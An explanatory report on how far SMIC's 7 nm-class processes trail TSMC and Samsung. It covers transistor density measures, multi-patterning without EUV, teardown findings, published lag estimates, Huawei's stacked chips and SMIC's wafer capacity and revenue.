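# SMIC compared with TSMC and Samsung: how far behind is China's best chipmaking process?

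## How is one chipmaking process compared with another?

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, is China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips that other companies design). Analysts usually compare it with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, and with the foundry division of South Korea's Samsung Electronics. All three build chips layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. For each patterned layer, a lithography machine projects light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print. TSMC and Samsung print the finest layers of their newest chips with extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). SMIC's production machines use only deep-ultraviolet light (DUV),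 at 193 nm.

SMIC cannot buy EUV machines because only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. ASML once had a Chinese order for a $150 million machine, and press reports named SMIC as the customer. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the Dutch government decided not to renew the export licence after American lobbying. In December 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce added SMIC to its Entity List, so American exporters need a licence to sell to it. The department by default refuses licences for items needed only for processes of 10 nm and below.

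In June 2026, ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one, after a report that American officials feared one had reached the country (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). China is trying to build its own. TrendForce (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, described a Chinese prototype that generates EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

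### Node names, pitches and density

Manufacturers sell their processes under names such as "7 nm" or "5 nm", which the industry calls nodes. The number was once the length of the transistor's gate, the strip that switches the current on and off. Each new number was about 0.7 times the last, because shrinking a circuit to 0.7 of its length and width halves its area. Around 2000, the names stopped matching the dimensions. Gates in the 7 nm generation were about 15 nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*. Manufacturers now choose the node names themselves, so two companies' "7 nm" processes may differ.

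Three measurements are more informative. Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next. Cell height is the height of a standard cell, one of the small ready-made circuits that designers arrange in rows to build a processor. Metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next, and it varies among the dozen or so layers of wiring above the transistors. Gate pitch largely determines a cell's width, and that width times the cell height gives the cell's area.

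Transistor density combines these into one figure, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Simply dividing a chip's transistor count by its area will not do, because the answer depends on how much memory the designers included and how fast they wanted the chip to run. Mark Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, proposed measuring two common cells instead:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a two-input NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

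The NAND gate is a very small logic circuit with four transistors. The scan flip-flop is a larger circuit that stores a bit, and SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic* (2018) counts 36 transistors in it. The weights reflect the mix of small and large cells in a typical design. Bohr was an engineer at Intel, which stood to gain if customers looked at density rather than at its rivals' node names. But outside laboratories can check the density of any chip they buy, and they have adopted the measure.

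For example, SMIC's newest process, N+3, has a gate pitch of 57 nm and cells 228 nm high, according to Ahmad and Wagner (2026), *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a laboratory study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. A NAND gate on such a process is three gate pitches wide, with two for its gates and one for the break that isolates it from its neighbour. Its four transistors therefore occupy an area of 171 by 228 nm, a density of about 103 MTr/mm². Ahmad and Wagner's total for the process is 113.4 MTr/mm², which implies that the flip-flop is denser, at about 130 MTr/mm².

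The formula does not measure speed or power. Ahmad and Wagner found that the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030, an N+3 chip, draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. The difference comes partly from Huawei's core design and partly from the process, but no one could have predicted it from a density figure. The formula also omits yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and cost, which can vary because a foundry can reach the same density in few manufacturing steps or in many. Bohr also left out on-chip memory, which scales differently from logic, and wanted manufacturers to report the size of a memory cell alongside the density figure.

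A chip's density also depends on which cells its designers choose. TSMC's N6 process, for instance, comes with a compact set of cells and a faster, larger set, and designers mix the two on one chip. Published densities usually describe the compact set, so a fast processor will be less dense than the published figure for its process.

### Fine lines without EUV

DUV machines can make 7 nm-class chips, but the finest layers need more than one exposure. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* gives the resolution of two of ASML's immersion DUV models, which shine the light through a film of water, as 38 nm. That is the width of one line, so the finest pitch a single exposure can print, counting the line and the gap beside it, is about 76 nm. Several of the middle wiring layers on N+3 have pitches of 80 to 82 nm, just within that limit. The lowest wires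 and the fins (the upright ridges of silicon that carry the current through each transistor) have pitches of about 30 to 44 nm, so SMIC needs multi-patterning, which builds one pattern in several rounds, to make them.

The obvious method is to print every second line with one mask and then fill in the others with a second. Two interleaved patterns of 80 nm ought to give 40 nm. In practice the second mask never lands exactly where it should, and Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, puts the allowance for this error at 10 nm, which leaves 50 nm as the practical minimum. Self-aligned double patterning avoids the loss by printing only once:

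1. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary ridges, called mandrels, at twice the pitch the foundry wants.
2. A deposition tool covers the ridges with a thin, even film. An etching tool then strips the film from all the flat surfaces, so that it survives only as a narrow wall, or spacer, on each side of every ridge.
3. A second etch removes the ridges. Two spacers now stand where there was one ridge, and the pitch has halved.
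4. The spacers serve as a stencil for etching the layer beneath.
5. Further masks, called cut masks, remove stretches of line where the circuit needs a break.

In quadruple patterning, the foundry uses the first set of spacers as ridges and repeats the coating and etching, which halves the pitch again. Ahmad and Wagner worked out that SMIC makes the fins of N+3 this way, reducing a printed pitch of 128 nm to 64 nm and then to 32 nm. The two wiring layers with pitches of 38 and 40 nm are consistent with double patterning at its limit. The lowest wiring layer, M0, has a pitch of 32.5 nm and needs quadruple patterning.

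Every round adds deposition, etching and inspection steps, so each wafer occupies expensive machines for longer. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* lists hundreds of steps for SMIC's previous process. Each round also worsens an error called pitch walking, as The Chip Collective's *How To Write Small and Do Other Things Small Part 2* explains. The spacers become the final lines, so their thickness sets the position of those lines, and a film that is slightly too thick narrows one set of gaps and widens the next.

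Self-alignment also does not remove the older problem of aligning one mask with another. The cut masks and the vertical connections between layers must still line up with the right lines. The M0 wires on N+3 are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, so only about 10 nm separates them, and an error of a few nanometres can ruin a connection or create a short circuit. An EUV machine can print lines of this pitch in a single exposure, without most of these steps.

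Resolution will therefore not stop SMIC. Scotten Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, calculated that quadruple patterning can reach a pitch of 20 nm, fine enough for any 3 nm process. But he expected it to require a great many cut masks, raise costs sharply and tightly restrict what designers may draw.

### SMIC's narrow wires and Intel's 18A

The M0 wires of N+3 made news in June 2026 because their 32.5 nm pitch is tighter than the 36 nm that Ahmad and Wagner give for Intel's Panther Lake processor. Intel makes Panther Lake on 18A, its most advanced process in volume production, so a Chinese foundry without EUV appeared to have overtaken Intel. Ahmad and Wagner, whose title makes the comparison, called it "true, but incomplete" in their opening paragraphs.

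Intel's 18A process supports a metal pitch of 32 nm, but Intel chose 36 nm for Panther Lake because the chip relies heavily on the larger, faster type of cell. Intel also needs narrow wires less than other foundries do. They run power and signals through the same wiring above the transistors, whereas 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, which frees the front for signals. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* reports Intel's own estimate that this raises density by roughly 10% while allowing wider pitches on the front.

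M0 carries signals only within a cell, and narrowing its pitch does not by itself make the cell smaller. SMIC's previous process, N+2, had four M0 wires between the power lines of each cell, at a pitch of about 40 nm. N+3 has five, at 32.5 nm. The wires take up about the same height in both (4 × 40 = 160 nm and 5 × 32.5 = 162.5 nm), so SMIC used the finer pitch almost entirely to fit an extra wire, which makes the cell easier to connect up. The M0 pitch fell by 19% between the two processes, but the cell height fell by only 9.5%.

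The density formula gives the opposite order. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density 38% below that of 18A's compact cells, which means Intel fits about 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area. They estimate that even the larger cells with the 36 nm pitch, which Panther Lake mainly uses, reach around 164 MTr/mm², against 113.4 for N+3.

### Teardowns and SMIC's three 7 nm-class processes

SMIC publishes little about its advanced processes, so nearly all of these figures come from teardowns. A laboratory buys a phone or computer, extracts the processor and photographs the bare silicon, where markings and familiar layout features can identify the manufacturer. It then cuts the chip in two perpendicular directions and images the cross-sections with an electron microscope. One direction shows the fins and half of the wiring layers, and the other shows the gates and the remaining layers.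 Analysts measure the pitches and compare them with those of known processes.

Ahmad and Wagner worked from a handful of slices and warn that the smallest dimensions they measured are approximate. On their control chip, made on TSMC's N6, they measured a fin pitch of 34 nm, where published tables for the closely related N7 list 33 nm, and a wire pitch of about 43 nm, where they expected 40 nm. A gap of a few per cent between two processes is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. They also mistook a block of memory for an unusual kind of logic until a chemical analysis of the slice revealed the error.

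A teardown also cannot identify the machines that made a chip, as Jason Abt writes in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process* for TechInsights, the Canadian company that long dominated this trade. Ahmad and Wagner can tell double from quadruple patterning in their images, but not the wavelength of the light used, so they do not assign any layer to EUV. The conclusion that SMIC works without EUV comes from the export record, and the heavy multi-patterning is consistent with it.

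TechInsights was the first to document each of the three processes. In July 2022 it reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that it had found SMIC's 7 nm technology, called N+1, in a Bitcoin-mining chip. It was disputed whether N+1 counted as a 7 nm process. Jones pointed out that its gate pitch and a key wire pitch were the same as in TSMC's 10 nm process, and that its fins were farther apart than in that process. But shorter cells and narrower breaks between them raised its density to 89 MTr/mm², close to that of TSMC's and Samsung's first 7 nm processes, and he accepted it as 7 nm-class. He also doubted reports that SMIC had simply copied TSMC, because the two processes differed in too many ways.

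N+2 followed in 2023, in the Kirin 9000S processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Within about a day, TechInsights concluded that SMIC had made the chip with a 7 nm process. Features on the silicon pointed to SMIC. The dimensions were finer than in SMIC's 14 nm process and coarser than in 5 nm chips, and the pitches of the gates, fins and lower wires matched 7 nm. This was a bigger step than one might expect from the similar label, because a phone processor needs dense memory and many other kinds of circuit that a Bitcoin miner can do without.

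Rumours then spread that Huawei's Kirin X90 laptop chip used a Chinese 5 nm process. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that it used N+2 again, and described N+3, which had not yet appeared, as SMIC's 5 nm node. N+3 later appeared in the Kirin 9030, the chip in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classed it as a denser, further shrunk version of the 7 nm technology, but "significantly less scaled" (less shrunk) than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

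| Process | Identified in | Date | Gate pitch | Cell height | M0 pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | MinerVa Bitcoin miner | July 2022 | not public | not public | not public |
| N+2 | Kirin 9000S | 2023 | about 63 nm | 252 nm | about 40 nm |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030 | December 2025 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 32.5 nm |

The first row has blanks because TechInsights sells its full reports to subscribers and publishes only summaries. Jones withheld the exact pitches of N+1 for that reason. The dimensions for N+2 and N+3 come from SemiAnalysis, which published a large part of its Kirin 9030 study for free to advertise a new teardown laboratory in Oregon and keeps the rest for paying readers. SemiAnalysis competes with TechInsights and, in the same article, accuses it of underinvesting in equipment. Although neither firm had a reason to support the other's result, both found that N+3 is more advanced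 than N+2 but less advanced than 5 nm.

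## How many years does SMIC trail TSMC and Samsung?

SMIC's N+3 is about as dense as N6, an improved 7 nm process that TSMC has run in volume since 2020. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per mm² and N6 at 107.7 million. Both have a gate pitch of 57 nm, so the 5% difference comes entirely from cell height, which is 228 nm on N+3 and 240 nm on N6.

The same arithmetic gives N+2 a density of about 93 MTr/mm², if its cells are laid out like N+3's. Gate pitch times cell height is 63 × 252 = 15,876 nm² for N+2 and 57 × 228 = 12,996 nm² for N+3, so N+3 fits 22% more cells into the same area. Finished chips also show a reduction in area. The mid-sized processor cores in the Kirin 9030 have almost the same design as those in the Kirin 9020, an N+2 chip, but take up about 22% less area. The cell dimensions alone predict 18% less, and Ahmad and Wagner think better layout probably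 accounts for the rest.

To reach this density, SMIC needed a technique that TSMC's N6 does not. On N+3, the electrical contact to each gate sits directly above the working part of the transistor, which allows a shorter cell. N6's faster cells have three fins per transistor, but Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030.

The next step up is 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner's figures imply about 138 MTr/mm² for both TSMC's N5 and Samsung's 4 nm process, SF4, about 22% above N+3. This agrees with TechInsights' judgement that N+3 is well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. A week later, in *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025), the firm described N+3's performance as approaching the 5 nm class. This is compatible with its earlier judgement, which was about dimensions rather than how well the chip runs.

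Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, gives a density of about 224 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) for TSMC's N3P, an improved 3 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner calculate 460.2 MTr/mm² for an AMD chip that stacks an N2 (2 nm) die on an N3P die. Subtracting the N3P figure leaves about 236 MTr/mm² for N2.

| Process | Density (MTr/mm²) | First volume production |
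|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 and Samsung 7 nm | about 90 | 2018 |
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | 2023 |
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | 2020 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | 2025 |
| TSMC N5 | about 138 | 2020 |
| Samsung SF4 | about 138 | 2021 |
| TSMC N3P | about 224 | 2024 |
| TSMC N2 | about 236 | 2025 |

Samsung started 3 nm production in 2022 and 2 nm production in 2025.

### Lag at equal density

The lag at equal density is the time between a rival's first volume production at a given density and SMIC's. SMIC's N+2 is about as dense as TSMC's N7. TSMC began using N7 in 2018 and SMIC began mass production on N+2 in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC*, so SMIC was five years behind. Samsung also started 7 nm production in 2018, so SMIC trailed it by five years too.

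SMIC's N+3 has no exact counterpart. Its density is almost midway between those of TSMC's N7 (2018) and N5 (2020). If TSMC's density had risen steadily between the two, it would have matched N+3's in 2019, six years before N+3 appeared in phones in late 2025. N7 was less dense than N+3 and N5 was denser, so the lag cannot be much more than seven years or much less than five. Samsung reached 138 MTr/mm² a year later than TSMC, so the same calculation puts SMIC between five and six years behind Samsung.

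SMIC's lag seems to have grown between N+2 and N+3, by about a year against TSMC and perhaps half a year against Samsung. The evidence is weak because the dates are accurate only to the year.

The ratio between the two companies' densities has changed less than the lag in years. SMIC raised its density by 22% in the 2.3 years between N+2 and N+3, or about 9% a year, while TSMC averaged about 10% a year between N5 and N2. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. The lag in years can grow even if the ratio holds, because TSMC went from about 90 to 138 MTr/mm² in two years. At 9% a year, SMIC would need more than four years to get from N+2 to 138 MTr/mm².

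### Why the estimates run from three years to fifteen

Several published estimates compare manufacturing processes, as the calculation above does, and put the gap at four to six years. TechInsights' newsletter *The Chip Insider* put SMIC four years behind in 2023 and six in 2026. Its author was objecting to the description of N+3 as a "significant advancement", the phrase used in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. The six-year estimate agrees with the density calculation. The four-year estimate is a year shorter than the gap calculated from N+2's dates, and would fit N+1 better, since that process appeared in 2022.

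Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, put the gap at five to six years in December 2024. He reasoned that Huawei's latest phone chip used a type of process that TSMC had introduced in 2018, according to Taiwan News. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2024 that China was five years behind in manufacturing advanced logic chips commercially. It put China only two years behind in designing them, according to Evertiq's *China is 5 years behind global chip leaders, says report*.

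The three-year estimates compare finished products. Hiroharu Shimizu, who runs the Tokyo teardown firm TechanaLye, compared the Kirin 9010 from an April 2024 Huawei phone with the Kirin 9000 from a 2021 Huawei phone. SMIC made the 9010 on its 7 nm process, and TSMC made the 9000 at 5 nm. In Nikkei Asia's *China's chip capabilities just three years behind TSMC, teardown shows*, Shimizu judged their performance to be similar, although the SMIC chip was slightly larger, at 118.4 mm² against 107.8 mm². At the densities in the table above, the SMIC chip had room for about a quarter fewer transistors. Huawei's designers therefore deserve much of the credit for matching the older chip, as Shimizu acknowledged, and the comparison understates the lag in manufacturing.

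In September 2026 the investment research firm Bernstein put Huawei's phone chips about three years behind Apple's, down from four for the previous generation. 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026), a Chinese news report on Bernstein's analysis, says that Huawei's new Kirin 9050 Pro beat Apple's A17 Pro, a 3 nm chip from 2023, in multi-core performance. Bernstein credited the chip's architecture more than any process shrink.

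Estimates of ten years or more refer to the time China would need to catch up. Asked about TechanaLye's finding in 2024, Wu Cheng-wen, the head of Taiwan's National Science Council, said China's chip industry was more than ten years behind Taiwan's. He argued that TSMC was moving to 2 nm while its Chinese counterpart could barely make 7 nm chips. TSMC took seven years to get from 7 nm to 2 nm, so China would have to progress more slowly than TSMC did for catching up to take more than ten years.

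Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive of ASML, gave the longest estimate. He told the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024, "By banning the export of EUV, China will lag 10 to 15 years", as translated in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. A rough check supports this. TSMC began using EUV in 2019. If China's EUV prototype leads to working chips in 2028 or 2030, the two dates mentioned earlier, China will be nine or eleven years behind in that technology, and volume production would take longer.

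| Estimate by | Date | Years behind | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechanaLye | 2024 | 3 | Performance of phone chips from SMIC and TSMC |
| Bernstein | 2026 | 3 (previously 4) | Huawei's phone chips and Apple's |
| ITIF | 2024 | 5 | Commercial manufacture of advanced logic chips |
| Chris Miller | 2024 | 5 to 6 | Dates of similar processes |
| TechInsights | 2026 | 6 (4 in 2023) | SMIC's process technology and TSMC's |
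| Wu Cheng-wen | 2024 | more than 10 | The Chinese and Taiwanese chip industries |
| Christophe Fouquet | 2024 | 10 to 15 | China and the West, with EUV banned |

### Speed and power

Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro, the faster version of Huawei's first N+3 chip, performs about as well as three-year-old Android flagships. Its graphics processor narrowly beats the one in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, from 2022. The newest Qualcomm and MediaTek chips are 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast in the same graphics tests.

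The chip compares less well on efficiency. The Apple low-power core mentioned earlier does 5.4 times as much integer work per watt as the Kirin's main core. This ratio exaggerates the difference between the processes, because a core running near its top speed is less efficient than one designed to save power.

The main core of Apple's M1, a 2020 chip made on TSMC's N5, is a fairer comparison because it and Huawei's core both draw about 4.5 watts. Apple's core has 57% higher integer performance than Huawei's, which is from a late-2025 chip. Apple's core does 35% more work per clock cycle and runs at a clock speed about 16% higher. Work per cycle depends mainly on the design of the core, and clock speed at a given power depends more on the process. The effects of design and process are hard to separate fully, since a denser process also lets designers fit wider cores and larger caches.

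### Does stacking close the gap?

Huawei works around the limits of SMIC's processes with LogicFolding, which splits a processor's circuits across two or more dies stacked face to face. Signals can then travel a short vertical distance instead of along a long wire across the chip, so the processor can run faster or use less power. The first chip built this way, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in September 2026 in a folding phone. TechNode reports Huawei's claim that transistor density rose from 155 million to 238 million per square millimeter without a finer process.

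Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but divides the total by the area of one layer. Each layer therefore averages 119 million transistors per square millimeter, less than the 155 million that Huawei gives for the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro.

These figures are also on a different scale from the foundry densities above. Huawei's 155 MTr/mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro corresponds to 113.4 by the standard formula, a ratio of about 0.73. Ahmad and Wagner's version of Huawei's roadmap has nearly the same ratio: it gives targets of 215 for 2030 and 295 for 2031, where Epoch AI gives 292 and 400. At that ratio, Huawei's 238 for the Kirin 9050 Pro becomes about 174 over the chip's footprint, or 87 per layer. The stack as a whole is therefore denser than N5 and well below N3P. 快科技 describes the 238 as close to TSMC's first 3 nm process, but that comparison mixes the two scales.

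A laboratory has since cut the chip open for Geekerwan, a Chinese hardware-review channel. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the analysis concluded the computing die was made on N+3 and the other die, which holds cache (fast on-chip memory) and input/output circuits, on the older N+2. IT之家's *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that an online analyst reached the same conclusion from photographs by Kurnal Insights, another teardown group. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it.

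If the identification is right, it partly explains why a second layer raised density by only 54%. N+2 is less dense than N+3, and the vertical connections that carry power and signals up through the lower die occupy about 8% of its usable area. But an N+3 layer on top of an N+2 layer with that loss would reach about 270 on Huawei's scale, so these two causes do not explain the whole shortfall. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei has so far folded only part of the chip and will spread more of it over both layers in later generations.

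The teardown also shows that each major block of the chip spans both dies, but in the main core most of the execution units are on the top die and the caches are directly underneath. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) likewise describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output. The first LogicFolding chip is therefore closer to stacked memory than Huawei's name for it suggests, though it has much denser connections than AMD's V-Cache, which only adds a die of memory. Ahmad and Wagner had distinguished the two designs in June, before the chip was out, because Huawei planned to divide the logic itself between layers.

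The benefits are real. Huawei claims that at equal performance the main processor cores use 41% less power, the graphics processor 58% less and the AI processor 66% less, figures reported by Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*. Geekerwan's own tests, which 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) summarises, found that the processor's power use at the same clock speed had fallen by more than 30%. They also produced these scores in Geekbench 7, a standard speed test:

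| Chip | Year | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |

The Kirin 9050 Pro beats the A17 Pro, Apple's 2023 chip, by 5% when using all its cores, which fits Bernstein's three-year estimate. On a single core, the A17 Pro is 50% faster. The Kirin ran at a lower clock speed because the test had not been adapted to Huawei's operating system, and 快科技 suggests that its real performance is 10 to 15% higher. Even with 15% added, its single-core score would be about 2,085, far below the A17 Pro's.

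Stacking has narrowed the gap between products without changing the gap between processes, and other companies can stack too. AMD's two-layer chip has 460 million transistors per mm² of footprint in 2026, while Huawei's roadmap for stacked chips reaches 295 million in 2031.

### A possible N+4

SMIC can still make each layer denser. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor, N+4, could reach 137.8 MTr/mm², about the same as TSMC's N5 or Samsung's SF4. This assumes that SMIC reduces the cell height from 228 to 198 nm and the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm.

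To shorten the cells, SMIC would have to cut the M0 wires per cell from five back to four, leaving less room to connect the transistors. It would also have to narrow the insulating gap between the two types of transistor in each cell, as Intel and TSMC have done on later processes. The wiring layer that links neighbouring cells would need a pitch of about 35 nm instead of 40, which is too fine for double patterning, so SMIC would need quadruple patterning there as well. The layer between that one and M0 would probably need it too, unless SMIC accepted fewer wires. Intel has already made chips with a gate pitch of about 54 nm without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner consider each step plausible but expect the combination to be harder, slower and more expensive than the move from N+2 to N+3.

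Epoch AI thinks Huawei will probably use N+4 in a chip due in late 2028. If the process first appears then, SMIC will match the density of TSMC's N5 eight years after N5 was introduced, and the density of Samsung's SF4 seven years after SF4 was. If N+4 appears first in a phone chip in 2027, each gap will be a year shorter, but SMIC will still be further behind at equal density than it was with N+3.

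## How many advanced chips can SMIC make?

In 2025, SMIC probably started somewhat fewer than 20,000 wafers a month on its 7 nm-class processes, although one estimate of its year-end capacity is 45,000 a month. TSMC started about 200,000 a month in the first half of 2026 on its 3 nm and 2 nm processes alone.

SMIC does not publish how many advanced chips it can make, and outside analysts count different things. Some count installed capacity, the number of wafers a foundry's machines could process in a month. Others count wafer starts, the number of wafers it puts into production, which lags behind capacity while engineers get new lines running at their full rate. The number of working dies depends on yield, the share of dies on each wafer that work.

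### Wafers per month

SemiAnalysis gives the highest estimate. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and they called this conservative. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's total output of advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers a month, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026).

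A Goldman Sachs forecast implies still lower output. The bank expects China's supply of advanced chips to grow 46% a year through 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026), and to reach 410,000 wafers a month, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. Those figures imply a supply of about 9,300 wafers a month in 2025 (410,000 ÷ 1.46¹⁰). Goldman's demand figures give a similar result. The bank expects demand to grow 17% a year to 619,000 wafers a month in 2035, which implies about 129,000 in 2025. It estimated that Chinese fabs met 8% of that demand, or about 10,300 wafers a month.

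| Estimate by | Wafers a month | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 | SMIC's installed capacity |
| Nikkei | under 20,000 in early 2026 | China's output |
| Goldman Sachs | about 10,000 in 2025 (implied) | China's supply |
| Morgan Stanley | 7,000 in 2025 | SMIC's wafers, mainly for Huawei's AI chips |

The Morgan Stanley figure comes from a snippet of a report that someone posted on social media, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

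Huawei's phone sales allow a rough check of these estimates. A wafer holds about 450 dies the size of a Kirin processor. If 70% of them work, as Epoch AI assumes in an example, 10,000 wafers a month would produce about 38 million phone chips a year. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, so phone chips alone could use up Goldman's implied total. Adding Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers for AI chips gives about 17,000 wafers a month, which fits Nikkei's figure.

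SemiAnalysis could still be right about capacity if many of the machines were new or idle at the end of 2025. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment before it could get the supporting machines, so some of that equipment might not form production lines that year. Tom's Hardware quotes the remarks in *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

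TSMC has far more advanced capacity than SMIC. TrendForce reports nearly 150,000 wafer starts a month at 3 nm in the first half of 2026, and 50,000 to 60,000 at 2 nm. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) puts 3 nm capacity slightly higher, at 160,000 to 175,000 in the second quarter. These figures leave out TSMC's 5 nm and 7 nm lines.

The industry association SEMI counted global capacity of 850,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2024 and expects 1.4 million in 2028, according to SMM's *SEMI*. Steady growth between those dates would give about 1.1 million in 2026, so even SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 would be 5 to 6% of the total. That total includes Samsung, but reliable figures for Samsung alone are scarce.

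### Planned expansion

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to TrendForce. SemiAnalysis expects 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Nikkei's sources said the national targets were 100,000 within one to two years and a further 500,000 by 2030.

The investment bank UBS has heard of a national target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. UBS also gives a figure of 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025. This probably refers to wafers added during the year, because the bank wrote of "combined capacity expansion" at several fabs, so it is not comparable with the estimates above. Tom's Hardware, however, treats it as existing capacity.

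Goldman assumes that SMIC will add 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity each year from 2026 to 2031. That would add 150,000 to 250,000 by the end of 2030, at most half of the 500,000 that Nikkei reported as the goal. Even this pace looks fast compared with SMIC's own guidance, in which Zhao expected total monthly capacity to grow by about 40,000 wafers during 2026 across all processes, old and new. If that figure includes the advanced lines, SemiAnalysis's increase of 15,000 fits easily within it, while Goldman's would take up most of the expansion or exceed it.

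### Why revenue misleads

SMIC earns almost as much revenue as Samsung's foundry division, but mostly from older processes. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives TrendForce's figures for the second quarter of 2026: $40.2 billion for TSMC (72.5% of the market), $3.3 billion for Samsung (5.9%) and $3.0 billion for SMIC (5.4%).

SMIC does not report revenue by process, but its revenue by use gives a rough upper limit on the share from advanced processes. Smartphones brought in 17% of second-quarter revenue and computers and tablets 16%, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). If SMIC counts Huawei's phone processors under smartphones and AI chips under computers, its advanced processes bring in at most a third of its revenue. The true share must be lower, because phones and computers also contain many simpler chips.

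*SMIC Explained*, an anonymous web page, cites a projection by the Chinese financial site East Money that SMIC will take in about $1.73 billion from Huawei phone chips and $309 million from Huawei AI chips in 2026. Together, those would make up 17% of SMIC's annual revenue, which is heading for about $12 billion after reaching $8.7 billion in the first three quarters. This suggests that older processes bring in about five-sixths of SMIC's revenue, though the evidence is thin.

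SMIC's low revenue per wafer also suggests that it relies on older processes. AnySilicon puts SMIC's total capacity in the second quarter at 1.097 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or about 488,000 of the 300 mm wafers used for advanced chips. SMIC used 93.7% of that capacity, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), so its $3 billion in revenue comes to roughly $2,200 per 300 mm wafer. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, and its revenue is about $10,300 per wafer. By TweakTown's figures, about two-thirds of TSMC's revenue comes from processes of 5 nm and below, and SMIC has no process that dense.

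SMIC's recent growth has come largely from simpler products. TrendForce attributed the 20% rise in the second quarter to early buying by PC makers, chips that support AI processors, server networking and flash memory. Zhao said power-management, specialty-memory and controller chips helped raise third-quarter revenue to a record $3.19 billion (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

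### Yield and die size

Dust, faulty films and misaligned patterns all ruin dies, and every extra patterning step creates more opportunities for them. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that escape them is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that gets 50% on one die gets 25% on a die twice as large.

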